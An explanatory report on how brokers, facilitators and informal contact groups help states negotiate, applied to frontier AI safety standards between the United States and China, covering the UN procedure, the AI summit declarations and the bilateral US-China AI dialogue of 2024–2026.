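# Brokers and Informal Contact Groups in Negotiating Frontier AI Safety Standards Between States

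## What brokers and contact groups do in negotiations between states

When many states negotiate, a few of them often help the rest agree. A state that does this, or a diplomat acting for one, is a broker. Some brokers work alone, while others bring a handful of delegations into an informal group that works on a dispute away from the main meeting. Diplomats have used both approaches for decades in talks on wars, trade, arms and the climate.

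Governments now have to decide whether to agree on common safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China lead in building those models, and neither readily trusts the other's reasons for wanting rules. Some people want other states to help the two reach agreement. Others would leave the matter to Washington and Beijing, and others want middle powers (states with diplomatic or technical weight, other than those two) to bargain as a bloc. Nearly all the evidence on brokers comes from subjects other than AI, and much of it from the United Nations, where the rules for producing a text determine how much a broker can do.

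### How the General Assembly makes a text

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly can make recommendations on almost anything within the scope of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Its resolutions guide the UN's own work but do not legally bind governments.

The UN Non-Governmental Liaison Service's *Negotiations and Decision Making at the United Nations* (2003), a guide for outside organisations, describes how a text gets from first draft to adoption. One or more governments usually sponsor a resolution and write the first draft. A draft can also come from UN staff, the chair of the talks, or a bloc such as the European Union or the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of 134 developing countries that negotiate jointly, often with China. For a large or contentious text, the president of the General Assembly commonly appoints two facilitators,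 one from a richer country and one from a poorer one, to run the talks and draft the text.

Delegates then go through the draft from start to finish, proposing cuts and additions. Square brackets mark wording that someone has yet to accept. Delegates meet again to discuss each revised draft, and remove the brackets as they agree on the wording. Most of this happens in informal consultations, which are closed and leave no official record; delegates say they make more progress without an audience. Many have to check each compromise with their governments. Towards the end, they negotiate paragraphs as a package, giving up one to keep another.

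When the drafters think the text is ready, they often put it under a silence procedure. They circulate it with a deadline, and if no state objects by then, the draft counts as agreed. A delegation that does object "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. The procedure makes agreement easier for reluctant governments, which can let a text they dislike pass without explicitly approving it.

Formal adoption is the last step. If no state objects, the Assembly adopts the text by consensus, which does not require every state to agree with it. A government that has accepted a paragraph it dislikes can still enter a reservation or record how it interprets the wording. If a state objects, the text can go to a vote. Most resolutions need a simple majority, but those on important questions, such as peace and security, need two-thirds.

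Diplomats work hard for consensus on non-binding texts, even when a majority would be enough, because the force of such a text comes mostly from the states that support it. *The Multilateral Politics of UN Diplomacy* (Laatikainen and Smith, 2017) takes up the political scientist Inis Claude's older idea that governments use the UN to collect approval for their positions from as many states as they can, and from the most impressive ones. A resolution on AI that passed over the objections of the United States and China would lack the approval of the two governments whose conduct matters most.

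The possibility of a vote shapes the talks even when nobody calls one. A lone objector in the Assembly has no veto, so it risks a public defeat if it holds out. The sponsors risk getting less support than they wanted. Both therefore have a reason to let somebody look for wording that would avoid a vote.

### Brokers, facilitators, contact groups and friends

A facilitator is formally appointed and answers to the whole membership, while a broker needs no appointment and can act only as long as the parties tolerate it. The roles overlap in practice, since a facilitator who privately sounds out two hostile delegations is also brokering.

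"Contact group" has two meanings in diplomacy. In peacemaking, it is a set of states that manages a conflict together, such as the group that Canada, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany formed in 1978 to work for Namibia's independence. The term also refers to a smaller meeting within a conference, where the governments that care most about a disputed passage narrow their differences and bring the result back while the larger meeting carries on. The UN Non-Governmental Liaison Service notes that only a core of delegates may enter. When the chair personally picks a few governments to deal with a sticking point, diplomats call them "friends of the chair".

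A group of friends is an informal set of states that supports a mediator, a process or a cause. It may include or exclude the opposing sides. Some groups are plainly partisan, such as the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter of the UN, which China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and other states formed in 2021. Whitfield (2025), in *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World*, warns that these labels do not show what a group does, how long it lasts or whether it has any effect. It is safer to ask who belongs to a group and whom it works for than to rely on its label.

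Laatikainen and Smith mention Austria, Botswana, Jordan and Turkey as moderates that have led attempts to build coalitions across the UN's regional and political groups. Such states have to cultivate contacts outside their own group while resisting pressure from inside it not to defect. They can be useful as brokers because a bloc that has laboriously settled its common position cannot easily change it without renegotiating among its own members. Two such blocs can end up repeating their positions to each other, and a delegate bound by neither may be the only person free to try out new wording.

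### Why states hide their limits

*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), by Jonas Tallberg, a political scientist at Stockholm University, gives the fullest account of why negotiators need a go-between. The paper is about chairs, the people who preside over talks, but the core of its argument applies to any trusted third party.

Tallberg distinguishes two ways in which talks break down. In the first, the parties learn what each side wants and find that no deal would leave all of them better off than they already are, so the talks rightly fail. In the second, such a deal exists but nobody can see it. The bargaining zone is negotiation theorists' term for the range of outcomes that every party prefers to no agreement. Tallberg regards a breakdown despite a bargaining zone as the true tragedy and attributes it to concealment.

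States have good reasons to conceal the least they would accept. A government that reveals its minimum invites the others to offer nothing more. It also struggles to get anything in return for concessions that everyone knows it was ready to make. So each side exaggerates how much it is giving up and plays down the value of what it receives. As a result, the range of deals that every side appears willing to accept shrinks or disappears. The problem grows with 50 or 150 states, because each must guess the limits of all the others.

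A go-between, such as the chair of a negotiation, helps if each party will say in private what it won't say in public. A chair who has heard each party's limits can see whether they overlap and write a text that falls inside the overlap. David Lax and James Sebenius, two negotiation scholars on whom Tallberg draws, add that this is safe if the go-between passes on only what it judges will not hurt the side that confided it.

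Tallberg expects chairs to favour their own interests when they can, because the information that lets them find a deal also lets them choose among deals. His evidence comes mainly from the European Union, whose member governments took turns in the chair. He examined how Germany and France conducted two sets of EU negotiations and found that the chair could both help governments reach agreement and shift the terms in its own favour. In his 2006 book, *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, he reports firm support for the theory in the EU but also raises the question of how far it applies elsewhere, given how unusual the EU is. EU governments bargain with one another constantly and under shared law, whereas rivals over AI do not, and a breach of confidence between those rivals would be harder to repair.

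An outside broker lacks a chair's power to decide who speaks, when the parties meet and whether they work from one text or several. It has to earn the parties' trust and can lose it quickly. It need not be neutral, though. Tallberg (2002) observes in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* that early writers on mediation insisted on impartiality, while most analysts now accept that mediators are seldom neutral and may even do best when they have a stake in the outcome. But the parties do need to believe that the broker will keep confidences and wants a deal.

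### An example with numbers

Suppose two states are negotiating how much AI developers must disclose about their safety tests, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything). The numbers that follow are illustrative.

State A wants more disclosure and would accept any rule at 40 or above. State B wants less and would accept anything up to 60, so the bargaining zone runs from 40 to 60. In public, however, A demands 70 and B offers 30, and an observer sees a gap of 40 points and no sign of a deal. If each government tells a broker its true limit without revealing it to the other, the broker can propose 50, which leaves each of them 10 points better off than its limit.

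50 is not the only right answer. A broker that favours openness could propose 58, and B would still prefer that to no agreement. Tallberg describes this room for brokers to pursue their own interests, which explains why states care who drafts the text.

The parties can also lie to the broker. If A claims a limit of 55, the zone seems to run from 55 to 60, and a broker who splits the difference will propose 57.5, which benefits A. If B also lies and claims a limit of 45, the reported limits no longer overlap, and the broker sees no room for a deal even though the real zone is 20 points wide. Parties that trust the broker are less tempted to bluff, but the temptation remains.

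If instead A's true minimum is 65 and B's true maximum is 55, a broker who hears both in confidence has nothing to propose. Even the midpoint, 60, would leave each state 5 points worse off than no agreement. An honest broker can tell the parties that there is no deal on these terms, which may save them a year of meetings, but brokerage alone cannot create a bargaining zone. That requires a change in the limits themselves. An accident might make both governments more afraid of having no rules. Or A might offer B something on another subject that B values enough to accept disclosure up to 70, which would open a zone between 65 and 70.

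### What the work consists of

The literature that Tallberg surveys sorts mediators into communicators, who carry messages; formulators, who devise terms; and manipulators, who use their own power to change what the parties stand to gain and lose. In a UN negotiation, the work divides into narrower tasks.

A broker's first task is to carry confidential information between states, because its other work depends on this. It meets each side separately, learns which demands are real, and decides what to pass on. For example, it can tell state B that state A would respond seriously to a serious offer, without betraying A by revealing its limit.

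Next the broker tests proposals by asking each government whether it could accept a given rule if the other side did too. The broker presents each proposal as its own, so a refusal does no harm, because neither government has turned down an offer from the other. Several rounds can give the broker a fairly good idea of which terms both governments would accept, even if they never state their limits outright.

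Brokers can use that knowledge to draft a single text. When there are competing drafts, delegations tend to defend their own. A single draft gets them discussing changes to the same sentences, and the drafter can leave out wording that would prevent agreement before anyone sees it. Drafting also gives brokers more influence than any of their other tasks, because many delegations will accept a tolerable sentence and save their objections for a bad one.

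Linking issues is the remedy for cases like the second one above. A government that gets little from a disclosure rule may sign if the same package includes help building its own testing laboratory. Tallberg grants that such packages can leave everyone better off, but cites a warning from older work on labour negotiations that too many items overload the negotiators. Linking every issue also gives each government something to block.

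Saving face matters because governments have audiences at home. A minister who has publicly demanded 70 can more easily accept 50 from a respected third country, or as part of a text the whole membership has agreed on, than from a rival. The silence procedure also helps governments save face.

Brokers can also host talks, offering a place to meet and deciding whom to invite. The host may be the only government that both sides will visit. Whitfield recounts that when war broke out in Sudan in 2023, the United States and Saudi Arabia convened ceasefire talks in Jeddah because no other mediators were acceptable to both armies. The talks produced a declaration within weeks, but the armies soon violated it, which shows how little a good venue can do by itself.

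### What Whitfield found about groups that worked

Teresa Whitfield has studied for two decades whether a broker does better with a group behind it. Her subject is peacemaking, mostly in civil wars. For her 2025 report, published by the International Peace Institute, she spoke with some seventy-five current and former officials and others involved in peace processes, adding to more than 200 earlier interviews. She counts four such groups in 1990 and more than thirty in 2009.

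The model that others copied dates from 1990, when the UN diplomat Álvaro de Soto, mediating between El Salvador's government and its insurgents, assembled four "friends": Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela. Each had its own relations with the two sides, and de Soto used the four to encourage and pressure them. The arrangement kept the friends from starting rival initiatives and made it harder for the warring parties to shop around for a more sympathetic mediator. The government and the insurgents reached a peace agreement in early 1992.

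Whitfield finds that every group faces a trade-off over size, because a small group can act but a larger one has a better claim to speak for those affected. She suggests building groups in tiers. In 1999, for example, a confidential core of five states handled East Timor's move towards independence within a looser support group of more than twenty. By contrast, a planning retreat for would-be mediators in Sudan drew thirty-two states and organisations in 2024. Participants endorsed better coordination, but that same month it emerged that the UN and the United States had been separately planning almost simultaneous talks between the two armies.

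Who belonged to a group mattered more than how many members it had. The friends of Georgia had five members, four Western states and Russia, and they divided along the same line as the parties to the conflict. The group controlled the drafting of Security Council texts for years but did not bring a settlement closer. Whitfield concludes that nobody should form a group whose members want fundamentally different outcomes and will put their own interests ahead of the common effort. However, a group of only like-minded members is prone to groupthink, and rivals can work together usefully when they share a strategic interest, as the United States, Russia and China briefly did over Afghanistan.

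The El Salvador group had one undisputed leader, de Soto, who compared himself to "a very authoritarian conductor". He later served as UN envoy to the Middle East, where the United States, Russia, the European Union and the UN worked as a "Quartet", and he left complaining that it had become "pretty much a group of friends of the US". Whitfield thinks the older, hierarchical model is now almost never possible, because too many governments want to lead. Successful cases still had skilled individuals committed to working with each other, sometimes without a formal group. In 2022, for example, Türkiye and the UN worked as partners to broker the deal that let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea.

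These findings should carry somewhat less weight when applied to AI. The groups that did well mostly worked on conflicts where neighbouring states wanted peace, so it is hard to say how much the groups themselves contributed. Whitfield also observes that groups of friends supporting an outside mediator were generally absent from conflicts that directly affected the interests of major powers. The major powers dealt with each other directly or formed their own group, as the five permanent members of the Security Council did with Germany and the European Union to negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear programme between 2013 and 2015. Frontier AI looks much more like these cases than like El Salvador.

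### Frontier AI as a subject for negotiation

A safety standard for frontier AI is an agreed rule or method for testing, reporting on or limiting the most capable models, and it may be voluntary or binding. It could specify which dangerous abilities developers must test for before release, how they protect a model from theft, and whom they tell when something goes wrong. It could also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a duty such as notification or extra testing begins. States can agree on standards in three kinds of venue. At the UN, which already has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, everyone has a voice and the procedures described above apply. The United States and China, which have agreed to hold bilateral talks about AI, can settle matters between the two governments that count most without consulting anyone else. A coalition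 of willing states can also draw up terms and press others to accept them, and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models takes this route. A coalition can move faster than the UN, but its standards will not reach the leading developers unless those developers' governments accept them.

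## The case for intermediary states bridging the United States and China

The case for intermediaries begins with the distrust between Washington and Beijing. If American officials proposed that developers report every model above a certain level of ability, Chinese officials might see an attempt to lock in the American lead. American officials might likewise see the same proposal from Beijing as an attempt to slow American companies down. Supporters of intermediaries think either government could accept a proposal from a third state that it would reject from its rival.

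A state on good terms with both the United States and China can also host their talks and help with wording. Chinese and American officials may mean different things by "security", for instance, and a drafter who talks to both can help them avoid words that would cause a needless dispute.

The most ambitious role for an intermediary state is to reassure each government that the other is keeping to an agreement. Suppose the two governments agree that no developer will release a model above some capability threshold. Each will want proof that the other is complying, but neither will want to hand over test results that show what its best models can do. A laboratory in a third country could, in principle, run the tests and report only whether a model had passed. The two governments would not have to trust each other, but both would have to trust the laboratory with some of their most valuable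 technology, which is a lot to ask.

### Tran's theory of technological swing states

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of which states could bridge the United States and China, and why. Ha-Chi Tran, of the London School of Economics, calls them "technological swing states", by analogy with the American states that neither party can count on in an election. Such a state has technical and political weight and deals with both powers, but cannot impose rules on others. It may have strong research, a hold on part of the supply chain, infrastructure such as data centres or undersea cables, or a voice in the bodies that write standards, but it need not have all of these. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and mentions Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates as emerging technological powers that the paper leaves out.

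Tran's theory starts from the problem that nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer, even with complete access to its inner workings. Tran expects this to last, partly because the models are so complex and partly because companies and governments gain from secrecy. Regulators therefore fall back on checking the developer's behavior, such as whether it ran the right tests, let auditors in and reported what went wrong. Medicines regulators similarly approve some drugs on trial evidence without knowing exactly how they work. This gives influence to whoever runs checks that others trust. Since Washington and Beijing cannot credibly verify each other's AI abilities or promises, Tran sees an opening for a capable third state to certify, mediate and translate between their systems of rules.

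Deliberate ambiguity is supposed to preserve that opening. Governments do not know whose chips, models or rules will prevail, and one that commits early may find it hard to change course, so they have good reason to delay and send mixed signals. Both powers have a reason to treat an uncommitted state well, because pressing it too hard might push it towards the other. Tran argues that a state in this position can deal with both sides and influence the rules that develop between them.

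This explains why a swing state might get good terms for itself better than it explains why anyone would use it as a go-between. A broker has to learn what each side would really accept, and according to Tallberg, the parties reveal that only to someone they trust. A government that keeps both powers unsure of its intentions may stay on good terms with both but give neither a reason to confide in it.

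### How much of this is brokerage

South Korea is the clearest case of hedging, which means keeping options open with both sides as insurance. It is an American ally and its factories depend on American equipment, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking tools to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, South Korea negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants. By mid-2025 the United States was signalling that it might revoke them. Tran shows a government using its importance to both powers to protect its own companies. South Korea was not carrying proposals between the two powers, and the waivers did not resolve any dispute between them.

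Singapore comes closer. It published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, has updated it since, and tries to keep its rules compatible with OECD principles, international technical standards and the data-protection rules of its South-East Asian neighbours. Tran calls this selective alignment: Singapore works with the United States, China and the European Union on particular tasks without taking sides. Its strengths lie in software, data and regulation, so it can change partners more easily than a country with billions invested in chip factories. All this would help Singapore broker an agreement, and may already help companies that work under several sets of rules. But Tran gives no example of Washington and Beijing both relying on a Singaporean audit or certificate to settle a dispute between them. The joint tests that national AI safety institutes run would be a better place to look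 for one.

India is the strongest of Tran's candidates for a broker because its case at least concerns a multilateral text. As chair of the G20 in 2023, India shifted discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran reports that later negotiations took up similar language. India belongs to American-led technology partnerships and also has a following among developing countries, so it can talk to governments that seldom talk to each other. But many developing countries wanted that language anyway, so India's influence on it is hard to judge. India also changed the focus of the discussion, which is different from settling a disagreement about safety.

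Tran uses ideas about networks as a way of thinking, without a formal model, and does not assume that the three governments acted on a deliberate strategy or offer a full causal theory. The cases make it plausible that some states are well placed to broker between the United States and China, but they contain little evidence that any state has done so on frontier AI.

### The objection that brokers use their position as leverage

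A state well placed between others can also use that position to bully them. Seulah Choi's *Where You Sit Matters* (2023), published in *International Interactions*, makes this case, finding that states in broker positions start more militarised disputes. Choi's 2021 doctoral dissertation, also titled *Where you sit matters*, contains an earlier version and sets out the data and method at length.

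Choi built a map of which countries had ambassadors in which others, from 1817 onwards, and gave each state a score called betweenness centrality. To compute it, take any two other states and find the shortest chains of embassies that connect them. The state earns the fraction of those chains that pass through it, and its total over all pairs is its score:

$$g(k) = \sum_{i \neq k \neq j} \frac{\sigma_{ij}(k)}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

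Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the number of shortest chains from state $i$ to state $j$, and $\sigma_{ij}(k)$ is the number of those that pass through state $k$. France earns one point for each pair of other states whose only shortest chain runs through it, and half a point if it is on one of two shortest chains. In 1817 France scored 24 and Britain 9.5, although Britain had nearly three times France's military strength on the standard index.

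The dissertation then examines who started militarised disputes with whom between 1817 and 2001. These disputes range from threats or shows of force to wars. Each of the 903,509 observations pairs one state with one possible target in one year, and in 1,484 of them the first state started a dispute. Choi controlled for military strength, major-power status, distance, shared borders, alliances, democracy and shared membership of international organisations.

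A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's broker score was associated with a 31 per cent higher chance of starting a dispute, compared with 18 per cent for the same rise in military capability. The baseline risk was small, at about 4.5 in 10,000 for a typical pair of states in a given year, so a 31 per cent increase brings it to roughly 5.9 in 10,000. Once a dispute had begun, the score had no detectable effect on whether the state that started it used force or fought a war.

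Choi thinks the position helps a state threaten others or win them over before a fight. China, for example, has ties to North Korea that South Korea lacks. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China loosened sanctions on the North and strengthened ties with it, as well as putting economic pressure on the South. As an example of winning others over, Choi cites Japan, which cultivated Britain and the United States before its 1904 war with Russia and persuaded them that Russia was the aggressor.

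Against Choi, a state can have many well-placed embassies without acting as a mediator. The dataset does not record whether a state carried a message, hosted talks or drafted a compromise. It also cannot identify states that stand between the two leading AI powers. Washington and Beijing have ambassadors in each other's capitals, so the shortest chain between them includes no third state, and Singapore and India earn no points for their access to both. The two powers themselves score very highly, with about 3,954 points for the United States and 2,808 for China in 2005. A finding about such states is rather weak evidence of how Switzerland would behave as host of a negotiation. Ambition may also explain part of the correlation, since governments with large ambitions abroad tend both to open embassies and to get into quarrels, and Choi's controls for power may not fully capture ambition.

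A weaker form of the objection still holds. A government that has influence because it can talk to both sides will have less once they talk easily to each other, so it may not want that to happen soon. It can also trade its help for favours on other subjects, or withdraw it if it decides that the process is partisan. Negotiators should judge a would-be broker by what it does with its access.

### The AI summits as a test of the host

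Since 2023, governments have held a series of AI summits, and each host has tried to produce a declaration that the others would endorse. The host controls the invitations and leads the drafting, which gives it some of the powers of a UN facilitator. Like the General Assembly's AI resolutions, the declarations are not legally binding.

| Summit text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Safety content |
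|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Frontier risks are the main subject |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Safety, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Plans for work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Safety is one aim among many |
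| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Security and trust form one of seven themes |

Britain got both the United States and China to endorse *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), which warned that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, by design or by accident. The UK Government (2023) announced the declaration as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, but it committed no country to a particular test or limit. India, South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland also attended the Bletchley summit (LUMSA, 2023).

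South Korea, which co-hosted the next summit with Britain, had less success with China. In the ministers' statement, which was more specific than the Bletchley text, governments said they would work on identifying the level at which a frontier model's risks become severe without precautions. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement. At the Paris summit, which France hosted and India co-chaired, China endorsed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson complained that the text included too little on national security.

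Both powers signed again in New Delhi. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists them among the signatories, along with Britain and Russia. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and found no concrete commitments in the text. Some outlets included the organisations in their count and reported 88 countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

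Broadening the text probably made it easier for the summit hosts to sign up dozens of countries that have no frontier developers and want access to the technology. The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while safety went from the main subject to one of seven "chakras", or pillars. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists economic growth, science and wider access to AI among the others. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive turn from hazards to spreading the benefits.

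Dilution explains the behaviour of the two leading powers less well. Both signed the Bletchley declaration, which had the strongest language about danger, but Washington refused to sign the Paris text, which said much less about it. The two declarations that both powers endorsed have little in common except that they required almost nothing of anyone. China did not support the one government statement that pointed towards a threshold. These few cases may suggest that both governments will sign a description of the problem more readily than a step towards a rule.

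The record does not fit the swing-state theory neatly either. Britain, a close American ally, got both signatures, whereas South Korea, one of Tran's swing states, did not. India fits the theory better. The same American administration that refused the Paris text in 2025 endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, so a change of government in Washington cannot explain the difference. Indian diplomats may have found wording that the French had missed, or the administration may have liked a summit devoted to growth and investment. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the text came out late on Saturday, though many had expected it on Friday. The delay would fit a last-minute negotiation, but without the successive drafts outsiders cannot tell who gave way or who persuaded them.

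Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and comes closer than any previous host to the traditional idea of neutral ground. Another declaration with a long list of signatures would add little to what Britain and India have already achieved. Getting the United States and China to accept even one modest duty, such as telling each other about serious accidents, would be much stronger evidence for the value of intermediaries.

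### What experts expect from informal diplomacy

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, July 2026), a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, provides some evidence on which duties to try first. It combined a literature review with expert surveys and interviews, with Latin America as the main case and the African Union as a secondary one. The general survey had 17 respondents, including diplomats, officials, technical experts, academics and people from companies and civil society. The team had trouble recruiting experts in Africa, and many respondents skipped the open questions.

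In the study, "informal diplomacy" means flexible talks that include companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. This is broader than brokerage by a third state, and the study does not test whether such a state can bring the United States and China together. Respondents thought the most feasible forms of cooperation were helping countries build expertise, reporting incidents and agreeing on a shared classification of risks. They thought the least feasible were sharing details of advanced models and sharing access to computing power. A host that wanted an early success would therefore do better to propose a common form for reporting accidents than to propose the third-country testing laboratory.

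Eighty-two per cent of respondents rated their concern about catastrophic risk at six or more out of ten. Respondents were less hopeful about agreement. Two-thirds of the answers about barriers to cooperation mentioned conflicting interests, especially between governments and companies, and respondents ranked political support as the most important feature of any coordination mechanism.

The Latin American respondents had a rather low opinion of informal diplomacy. On a scale from one to five, a third rated its effectiveness at two and 11 per cent at one. More than half gave a two to the chance that AI standards in the region would converge within two or three years. The percentages are consistent with a sample of nine people, in which one changed answer would shift a result by 11 points. Some experts were more positive in interviews. One said that informal dialogues had helped officials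 adjust details of regulation they might otherwise have missed, and called them "small pieces within a larger process".

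## The case for direct talks between Washington and Beijing

No third state has yet settled a dispute between the United States and China over frontier AI, and the two countries may not need one to. Only a government with authority over a developer can make it run a test or delay a release, so a standard that Washington and Beijing both enforced would cover most of the frontier, regardless of other countries' views.

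The two governments can also reach each other without an intermediary. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Whitfield's work on peacemaking gives this view some support, since major powers tended to deal with each other directly when their own interests were at stake.

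Supporters of direct talks can also argue that larger meetings bring in more complaints. When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to write shared rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister also put human control first, but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interpreted this as criticism of American controls on chip exports. Pakistan's objection is reasonable, but it concerns trade, and it could easily take up the time of a meeting on how to test models. Larger meetings also leak more, so an official who might tell one rival how a model helped a tester design a pathogen would be unlikely to tell 190 governments.

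The worry about leaks is the better argument, because China does not need Pakistan to bring up export controls. Xi made loosening them one of his main requests in Washington that same week. In November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

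The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue on AI safety then lapsed.

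The case for direct talks revived after April 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit the next month, but it is unclear how much they settled. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they had agreed to a new round of talks and announced few details. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* described the alert system as an idea the two leaders had discussed but not formalised.

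Trade officials gave the details in September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI, which leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry also placed it under the existing trade consultations. That gives the AI talks senior officials and a regular timetable, but it also exposes them to tariff disputes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

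On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced both a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced the same two things a day later but called the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the White House maintained both leaders had agreed on Trump's new name.

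On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release at their next exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the confirmed date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri described the exchange as still to come in an opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), and argued that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the exchange took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result.

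Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them.

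The two governments have kept talking, which is a point in favour of direct talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both that step and Bessent's praise for the military understanding, and neither side called the meeting off. But when each government describes an agreement separately, they may not have agreed to the same thing. A broker with a single draft would have made them settle the wording.

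### What former negotiators think is possible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups of people what this dialogue could achieve. One group had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was working on AI safety in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states. Kimmel did the research as a fellow at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and published it in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit.

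Both groups rated twelve possible topics from one to five for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two topics a better than 50 per cent chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached some agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which companies in both countries rely on.

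When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel includes the first three because specialists can discuss these threats in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. Neither wants a terrorist group to have help with a pathogen. Bessent seems to think similarly. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Kimmel's four topics do not include a general duty to test models before release, which Abiri wants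 discussed next.

Kimmel's discussion of the results omits the number of respondents, so small differences between topics are weak evidence. The contrast between the two groups is more interesting, and it is consistent with the history of failed talks that Kimmel describes alongside it.

Some dialogues ended because of unrelated events. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended its climate talks and several military and law-enforcement dialogues with the United States, but it stayed in the UN climate negotiations. This weakens the case for leaving AI to the two powers, since a government can punish its rival by cancelling a bilateral meeting, while walking out of a UN process also offends the other participants.

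In other cases a channel existed but nobody answered. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on an emergency telephone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. American officials had much the same experience in 1999, after their aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A third state could not have made the Chinese military answer, but it might have carried a message that Beijing did not want to be seen taking from Washington.

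The 2015 pledge on cyber theft broke down because of its terms. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, so neither could show that the other had broken its word. A promise to report a particular kind of event would be easier to check than a promise about motives, as long as the two sides defined the event.

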